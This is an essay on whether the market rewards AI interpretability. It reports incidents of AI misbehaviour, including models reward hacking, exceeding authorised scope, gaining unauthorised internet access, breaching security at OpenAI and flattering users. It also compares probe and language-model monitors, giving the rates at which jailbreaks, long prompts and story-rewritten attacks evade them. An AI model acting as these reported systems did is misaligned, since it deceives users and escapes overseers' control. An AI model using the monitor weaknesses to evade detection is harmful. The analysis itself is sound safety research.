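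Anthropic now calls the removal of these tasks a mistake that probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusual misalignment. In explaining the choice, the company mentions behavioural scores and usability but not interpretability. This is strong evidence against a simple version of the claim that commercial incentives favour understanding. Anthropic had a commercial reason to prefer the more usable model, and it did not understand the effects of its training well enough to see what it was giving up. It says it will not accept this sort of compromise for more powerful models.

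The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal behavioural tests. OpenAI could make that decision without knowing why the model overstepped. Withholding a model protects customers at least as well as a diagnosis would, but the developer loses sales, so it still has a commercial incentive to find the cause. An explanation might let it release a repaired model sooner, unless more retraining could do the same.

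OpenAI's and Google's published safety assessments have relied mainly on black-box methods. For GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI looked for deception partly by having a monitor read the model's chain of thought. Google gave Gemini 2.5 tasks that tested for stealth and situational awareness. OpenAI's later account of how it measures alignment also focuses on behaviour. Either company may use white-box evidence internally without publishing it.

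Anthropic's definition of misalignment would make behavioural testing insufficient in principle. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes the August 2026 definition, which covers harmful computation inside a model even if the output looks benign. The standard is what a reasonable person would think with full understanding, perhaps from interpretability tools "that may not currently exist". Anthropic therefore may not be able to check directly whether a model meets this standard, and has to make release decisions using indirect evidence.

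### The cases compared

| Case | How the developer noticed | Evidence about the cause | Main response | Was the cause shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery, April 2025 | User feedback and monitoring | Changes to reward signals | New prompt, then rollback | Inferred |
| Grok's posts, July 2025 | Public posts | Experiments with instructions | Old code removed | Shown, by xAI's account |
| Claude's poor answers, August to September 2025 | User complaints | Ordinary software debugging | Software fixes | Shown |
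| Opus 4.6's wrong languages, before release | Odd answers | Internals, then training data | Faulty examples identified | Strongly suggested |
| Mythos Preview's reward hacking, February 2026 | Review of behaviour in training | Contents of training tasks | Rollback and changed tasks | Inferred |
| Accidental chain-of-thought training, spring 2026 | Checks of training runs | Software configuration | Rebuilt training system | Traced to software |
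| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | Investigation of an attack | Agents' actions and writing | Containment and pauses | Motive inferred |
| Claude's cyber incidents, found in July and August 2026 | Search of test transcripts | Configuration, reruns, training data and internals | Isolation, monitors, tests and training | Access shown; root cause of behaviour not found |
| Claude's unintended actions, October 2026 | Review of tests and internal use | Actions in transcripts | Restricted internet access | Root cause unclear |
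| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Internal tests | None reported | Release shelved | Not reported |

Developers did more diagnosis than patching alone would require. They traced bugs, compared instructions, searched training data and ran controlled experiments. This gives some support to the weaker form of the commercial claim, in which understanding includes knowing what in the training or software caused a fault.

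There is little support for the stronger claim that developers invest in understanding a model's internals. Opus 4.6's language switching is the only case in the table where evidence from the model's internals led Anthropic to the cause. In the cyber incidents, such evidence mainly helped Anthropic judge whether the models' explanations were sincere. The other developers' accounts describe no comparable use of internals to diagnose a failure.

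The ten cases are too few and too varied for percentages to mean much. In four of them, interpretability could do little to help, because the cause was in a server, a prompt or a training configuration, or because the developer withheld the model. The Claude cyber incidents are the most informative. Anthropic had advanced white-box tools, a large collection of transcripts and a strong reason to find the cause, yet interpretability still made only a modest contribution.

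### Which failures become public

Developers decide which failures to describe, unless users or victims discover them first. GPT-4o's flattery and Grok's posts were obvious to the public, so OpenAI and xAI had to explain them. Anthropic chose to publish incidents that the affected organisations had not noticed. Another company might have found similar incidents and not disclosed them, which would make its record look better.

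A developer can also miss serious failures in its own records. Anthropic overlooked the January incident in its first search, and staff found it in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the scan. This wider search turned up the four known incidents again and nothing else of similar or greater severity. A company that examined only a sample could honestly have reported fewer incidents.

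The explanations are also selective, and the first one may be the most convenient. Anthropic at first emphasised a configuration error in an outside company's test, then found misalignment in its own models after more work. It deserves credit for correcting the record, but a less thorough company might have stopped at the first explanation. Anthropic has since published the main Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to give METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, so others can check the new explanation.

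OpenAI's two accounts of GPT-4o's sycophancy show that the detail available about a failure can depend on a developer's willingness to write more. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised better training, prompts and guardrails. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) criticised it as "relatively thin" but welcomed the second, which he compared to a good report on a service outage. Someone who classified the case from the first post alone would have learned much less about the role of the reward signals.

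Developers rarely describe routine repairs publicly. When Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its training environments in one month, it published the percentage and the general types of fault, but did not list the repairs. It disclosed February's three-day rollback only in August, in a post prompted by other incidents. Engineers presumably make many smaller changes to data, prompts and filters that outsiders never hear about.

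This selection could make interpretability look either more or less useful than it is. Suppose a developer fixes 500 faults in a year, 50 of them with help from white-box tools, and publishes reports on 10. Perhaps one report would mention interpretability if the developer chose the faults customers complained about most, and seven if it chose those with the most interesting explanations, though the true share is 10% in both cases. Anthropic has an incentive to choose interesting explanations because it wants a reputation for interpretability, but it also has reason to keep a profitable technique secret.

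Developers are likely to disclose more. Anthropic is setting up a regular process for reporting on its models' behaviour, with criteria for what to include. Ghaffary reports that the Trump administration now requires AI companies to notify affected parties and address security incidents that involve their models. This rule should bring more serious incidents to light, but it does not cover faults that engineers fix before they harm anyone. Engineers would probably use a cheap, reliable diagnostic tool most often on such faults.

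## Commercial demand for understandable models

Developers pay for tools that read a model's internals when those tools do a job more cheaply than the alternatives. Google uses one such tool, called a probe, to detect attempts to misuse Gemini, and Anthropic has built probes into its newer safeguards. In 2026 OpenAI considered buying an interpretability company for more than $5 billion. There is much less evidence that ordinary business customers will pay extra for a model because its developer can explain how it works.

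### Probes in commercial products

A developer that wants to stop people from planning cyberattacks with its chatbot can have a second language model read every request. If the second model is about as capable as the first, this can double the cost of answering. A probe is far cheaper because it uses activations the chatbot has to compute anyway. It only multiplies those numbers by a set of weights and adds up the results.

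Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, illustrate the difference with Google's open model Gemma 3 27B. They count 46 layers with 4,096 numbers in each. A linear probe that reads all of them needs one multiplication and one addition per number:

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A separate monitor with 4 billion weights needs about two operations per weight:

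2 × 4 billion = 8 billion operations per token

The probe therefore does about one 21,000th of the work, even though a monitor of that size is small by current standards.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google used the findings when it added probes to the public versions of Gemini. The researchers compared their probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they prompted to judge the same requests.

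| | Simple linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short requests | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks that develop over several messages | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks that use known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
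| Missed attacks that Gemini rewrote as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Overall weighted error | 6.18% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The overall error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and Google almost never wants to block an innocent customer. The selected probe had lower overall error than the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but higher error than Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kramár and colleagues say in one place that their probes perform better than language models, which is true only of Flash Lite among these three. The probe's advantage is that it costs less than one 10,000th as much to run.

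The best results came from having the probe decide the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones to Flash. When it sent 8% of requests to Flash, the overall error was lower than for either method alone, and one version had a lower error than Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. The cost saving is clear, but the gain in accuracy may not be real because the uncertainty ranges overlap.

Anthropic's newer safeguards work similarly. A linear probe scores every exchange while Claude is still writing its answer. If the score passes a threshold, a specially trained version of Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. Anthropic ran a month-long trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the Haiku model, and the system marked 0.05% of requests for refusal.

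Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe and the Haiku classifier tended to share fewer mistakes than two text classifiers did. Together, the probe and the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than either could alone. This gives some support to Nanda's argument that white-box methods are valuable because they may fail in different cases from black-box ones.

### What the saving is worth

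Anthropic reports that its system with the probe costs a fortieth as much as its most expensive earlier design, in which a Haiku-sized model read every exchange. The system costs about an eighth as much as another earlier design, which had already cut much of the cost by using a small text classifier to decide which exchanges a larger classifier should read.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's first classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. At that rate, a developer that spends $1 billion a year on running its models would spend about $237 million more to protect all of them.

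| Safeguard | Cost relative to the first classifiers | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| First classifiers | 100% | $237 million |
| Two text classifiers, no probe | 27.8% | $66 million |
| Probe and one text classifier | 3.5% | $8 million |

In this example, the probe saves up to $58 million a year, enough to pay 58 researchers $1 million each. That is more people than Anthropic's entire technical safety staff in 2025, according to the outside estimate. The true saving could be quite different, because Anthropic measured these costs on different models and may not run the classifiers on all of its traffic. But even a developer with no special concern for safety could see that this research might pay for itself.

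The other benefits are less certain. The new system's refusal rate of 0.05% is far below the 0.38% that Anthropic first reported for its classifiers, but slightly above the 0.036% for the two text classifiers without a probe. Hired attackers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the new system. At their rate against the two text classifiers, they would have found about 1.7, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

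Amodei had hoped that interpretability would set Anthropic apart, but probes have not given either company an exclusive advantage. Both published their methods in the same month, and the Google researchers' comparisons included a probe design that Anthropic had published in 2025. Probes are cheap and still worth using, but because rivals can copy them, they give customers little reason to choose one developer over another.

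### Whether a working probe counts as understanding

Marks argued that sorting prompts with a probe isn't interpretability if nobody learns anything from the direction it finds. The way Google and Anthropic built their probes supports him. For its research, Anthropic trained a probe to reproduce a text classifier's scores from Claude's activations, which didn't require anyone to find out how Claude represents a request for help with a chemical weapon.

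Google's researchers also partly automated the design of the probes. They used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs and produced a probe about as accurate as the one the researchers selected. Some of the later programs contained comments about obscure ideas such as "Holographic Attention", probably because the language model was sometimes prompted for crazy suggestions. Engineers can judge a design like this by its test results without following the reasoning behind it.

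They did need to understand why their early probes failed. The simple linear probe missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts because it averaged its scores over the whole prompt. Suppose 100 consecutive harmful tokens each score 10, and the other 899,900 tokens each score −1. The average is about −0.999, which looks harmless. The probe they selected averages over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest result, which here is 10. They found the root cause of the failure, but it was in the probe's arithmetic rather than in Gemini.

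A successful probe shows that the model's activations contain information about harmful intent that a small classifier can read. It does not show whether the model uses that information when it answers, or why the probe misses attacks disguised in a particular way. The selected probe missed 42% of the attacks that Gemini had rewritten as stories. Understanding how Gemini represents such stories might help, but engineers would probably first try adding more of them to the probe's training examples.

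Probes used in production are therefore good evidence that access to a model's internals has commercial value, but poor evidence that developers will pay to understand those internals.

### Goodfire and its backers

Goodfire, a start-up in San Francisco, is a better test of commercial demand because interpretability is its main business. Its chief executive, Eric Ho, argues that nobody knows how to fix AI models because nobody understands how they fail, which is close to saying that understanding them has commercial value. SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) reports that the company raised $50 million less than a year after its founding, in a round that Menlo Ventures led and Anthropic joined. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) reports that it raised another $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of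 $1.25 billion. The investors included the software company Salesforce and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt.

These sums are large for interpretability but tiny by the standards of the AI industry. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, according to thezvi, or about 700 times as much as Goodfire raised in the two rounds. That ratio exaggerates how much more enthusiastic investors are about Anthropic, because building frontier models requires huge numbers of chips. Baseten may be a fairer comparison, because it runs AI models for other businesses and does not have to train frontier models of its own. It has raised more than $2 billion and is valued at $13 billion, about ten times Goodfire's valuation.

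A high valuation reflects the sales investors expect, so it doesn't show that customers are buying now. Anthropic's stake in Goodfire looks more like an endorsement than a bet on large profits. *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a summary of The Information's reporting by the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic invested $1 million. That was 2% of the 2025 round, although it was also Anthropic's first direct investment in another start-up.

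Goodfire has named several partners, but it does not appear to have published its revenue or said which partners pay. One of its products, Silico, lets engineers look inside a model and adjust its parameters during training, according to the news aggregator PulseAugur's summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Engineers could use such a tool to find and repair faults before a model's release, and if the commercial claim is right, developers should want to pay for this kind of work.

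Some of the demand comes from scientists who want to learn what a model knows. The Arc Institute, a research organisation, used Goodfire's tools on its DNA model, Evo 2, and reported that the tools helped it extract new biological concepts. Goodfire also announced a partnership with the materials science company Radical AI in July 2025. A model that predicts the effects of DNA changes well may have learned biology that no person has worked out. Retraining or filtering the model won't reveal that knowledge, so scientists have a reason to pay for an explanation. This demand gives a frontier developer little reason to find out why its chatbot deceives people, unless the same tools work for both purposes.

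### OpenAI's approach to Goodfire

OpenAI's interest in Goodfire is the most striking evidence of demand. Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke several times with the startup in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to work out how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. A senior OpenAI manager suggested buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times its February valuation, or making some other commercial arrangement.

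They did not agree on a sale. IT之家 reports that Goodfire's leaders thought the company could be worth more in the long run by staying independent and selling its technology to several developers. They were in effect betting that the commercial claim is right, though they had an interest in believing it.

OpenAI and Goodfire then agreed to work together. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that will assess its models and safeguards. Goodfire's researchers will work inside OpenAI and use their own platform to examine models during training, looking for unexpected behaviour and helping to debug it. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish some. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* remarks that the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. That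 makes it less convincing as independent oversight but more relevant to demand, since a developer seems to have brought in specialists to help debug its own product. Neither company appears to have disclosed a price.

Government pressure could explain some of this. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in the same week, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. OpenAI also linked the assessments to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls. A company under that pressure would want respected outsiders to assess its models whether or not its customers cared about interpretability. But government pressure explains the November agreement better than the summer talks, which took place while OpenAI was still investigating the breaches.

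OpenAI may also have wanted particular people more than Goodfire's product. Altman was especially interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Interpretability experts are scarce, and a wealthy company might pay a very high price for a team of them. And OpenAI never spent the $5 billion, so the figure is weaker evidence than a completed purchase would be.

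Even so, the episode suggests that a serious failure can create a demand for diagnosis that ordinary sales do not. OpenAI could restrict its agents, pause training and add monitors without Goodfire's help, but its leaders still looked for someone who could explain what had happened. If other developers also start buying interpretability work from specialists, counts of their own staff will understate how much they invest in it.

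### What business customers ask for

Most companies that buy AI never see a model's activations and could not interpret them if they did. They can ask the developer for an explanation, or settle for test results, records of what the system did, and a contract that entitles them to compensation when the system fails.

*Baseten Brings High-Performance Inference for Open Models to Microsoft Foundry*, a product announcement from Baseten and Microsoft carried by Investing News Network, claims that businesses choose open models for control over cost, speed, customisation and compliance. The service lets customers keep their data in the United States, stores no prompts or answers, and lets administrators block particular models. Customers who reserve capacity also get contractual guarantees of performance. The announcement offers no explanation of the models' internals. Although it is an advertisement,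 sellers have good reason to advertise the features their customers ask about.

Financial rules require more explanation, though not usually of a network's internals. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, American lenders must be able to give applicants the specific reasons for refusing them credit. A lender could satisfy this by using a language model to collect documents and a simple scoring formula to make the decision. If an applicant's income is too low under the formula, the lender can say so without knowing how the language model works internally.

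The Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7, told banks to check that a model's design was sound, monitor its performance and compare its predictions with what happened. It said that if a supplier did not reveal how its model worked, a bank might have to rely more on two black-box methods, benchmarks and sensitivity analysis, the second of which means changing the inputs and observing how the outputs change.

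American health law gives software makers a similar incentive. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises clinicians can avoid regulation as a medical device, but only if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A product might show the patient's test results and the treatment guideline that supports its advice. A doctor can check these without knowing how the model reached the recommendation. This protects the patient if the doctor checks, but it doesn't ensure that the reasons shown are the ones that determined the model's answer.

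These rules create demand for reasons a person can check, which developers can often supply without interpretability. A better understanding of models might still open markets like the one Amodei described, in which the model itself decides who gets a mortgage. But lenders and regulators would first have to accept an account of the model's features as a specific reason for refusing a loan, and it is unclear whether they would.

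One way to measure demand for understandable models would be to offer buyers two equally accurate models, one of which costs 10% more and comes with tested explanations of its internal workings. The share who chose the more expensive model would show how many buyers thought the explanations were worth the extra 10%. Surveys in which buyers say they want "explainable" AI would be less informative, because a buyer might mean an audit log, a list of sources or an explanation of how the network works.

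### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic's S-1 would be a natural place to mention interpretability if it had become the advantage Amodei hoped for. Thezvi's close reading of the filing lists ten main points, and none is that safety or interpretability wins customers. He thinks the company treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem and tries to sound as much like a normal business as it can. By his account, the competitive danger Anthropic stresses is falling behind if it doesn't use AI to speed up its own development.

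This fits with Anthropic's statement to investors that the returns on its safety spending are unclear, but it is limited evidence. A commentator's ten main points may leave out a short passage on safety as a selling point, and companies are usually cautious in a prospectus because investors can sue over misleading claims.

Anthropic's position on slowing AI development also suggests that it expects to lose business from some safety measures. According to thezvi, it is willing to admit embedded evaluators even if other developers don't, but will slow its progress only if the rest of the industry does too. If caution raised sales enough to pay for itself, Anthropic would have less need to wait for its competitors.

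Anthropic's recent sales provide little evidence that interpretability protects a developer from competition. Its revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 45% more than in the second. thezvi considers this a weak quarter by Anthropic's standards and thinks the company did badly relative to OpenAI. He mainly blames the practical quality of its models, several of which users disliked. Anthropic had the most prominent interpretability programme in the industry throughout this period. Some customers may have stayed because they trusted the company's safety work, though it is impossible to tell how many from the revenue figures. Others evidently cared more about how well the models worked.

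### A narrower version of the claim

The evidence better supports the narrower claim that the market pays for cheap detection and reliable products, and for understanding only when it helps to supply them. Google and Anthropic adopted probes to make monitoring much cheaper. Both kept a language model to check the difficult cases, and neither needed to understand more fully how its model recognises an attack.

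On this view, demand for white-box tools depends on the alternatives. If small text monitors became cheap and accurate enough, a developer that cared only about cost would have little reason to keep its probes. If models wrote down less of their reasoning, the same developer might spend more on reading activations. Either way, it would base its spending on the tools' price and performance, and its engineers might never learn why the model misbehaves.

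OpenAI's interest in Goodfire is harder to explain this way, because OpenAI already had cheaper methods of containing its agents. It may have wanted an explanation because it could not tell which of those methods would prevent another breach. The narrower claim is consistent with this if a diagnosis is sometimes the cheapest way to make a product reliable. But companies might then seek understanding mainly after disasters, even though it would be most useful before them.

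Goodfire's future contracts could be a better test of demand than its valuation. A developer might hire it once because of a scandal or a promise to the government. If several developers kept renewing paid contracts through years without a serious incident, that would be good evidence that understanding their models saved them more than it cost.
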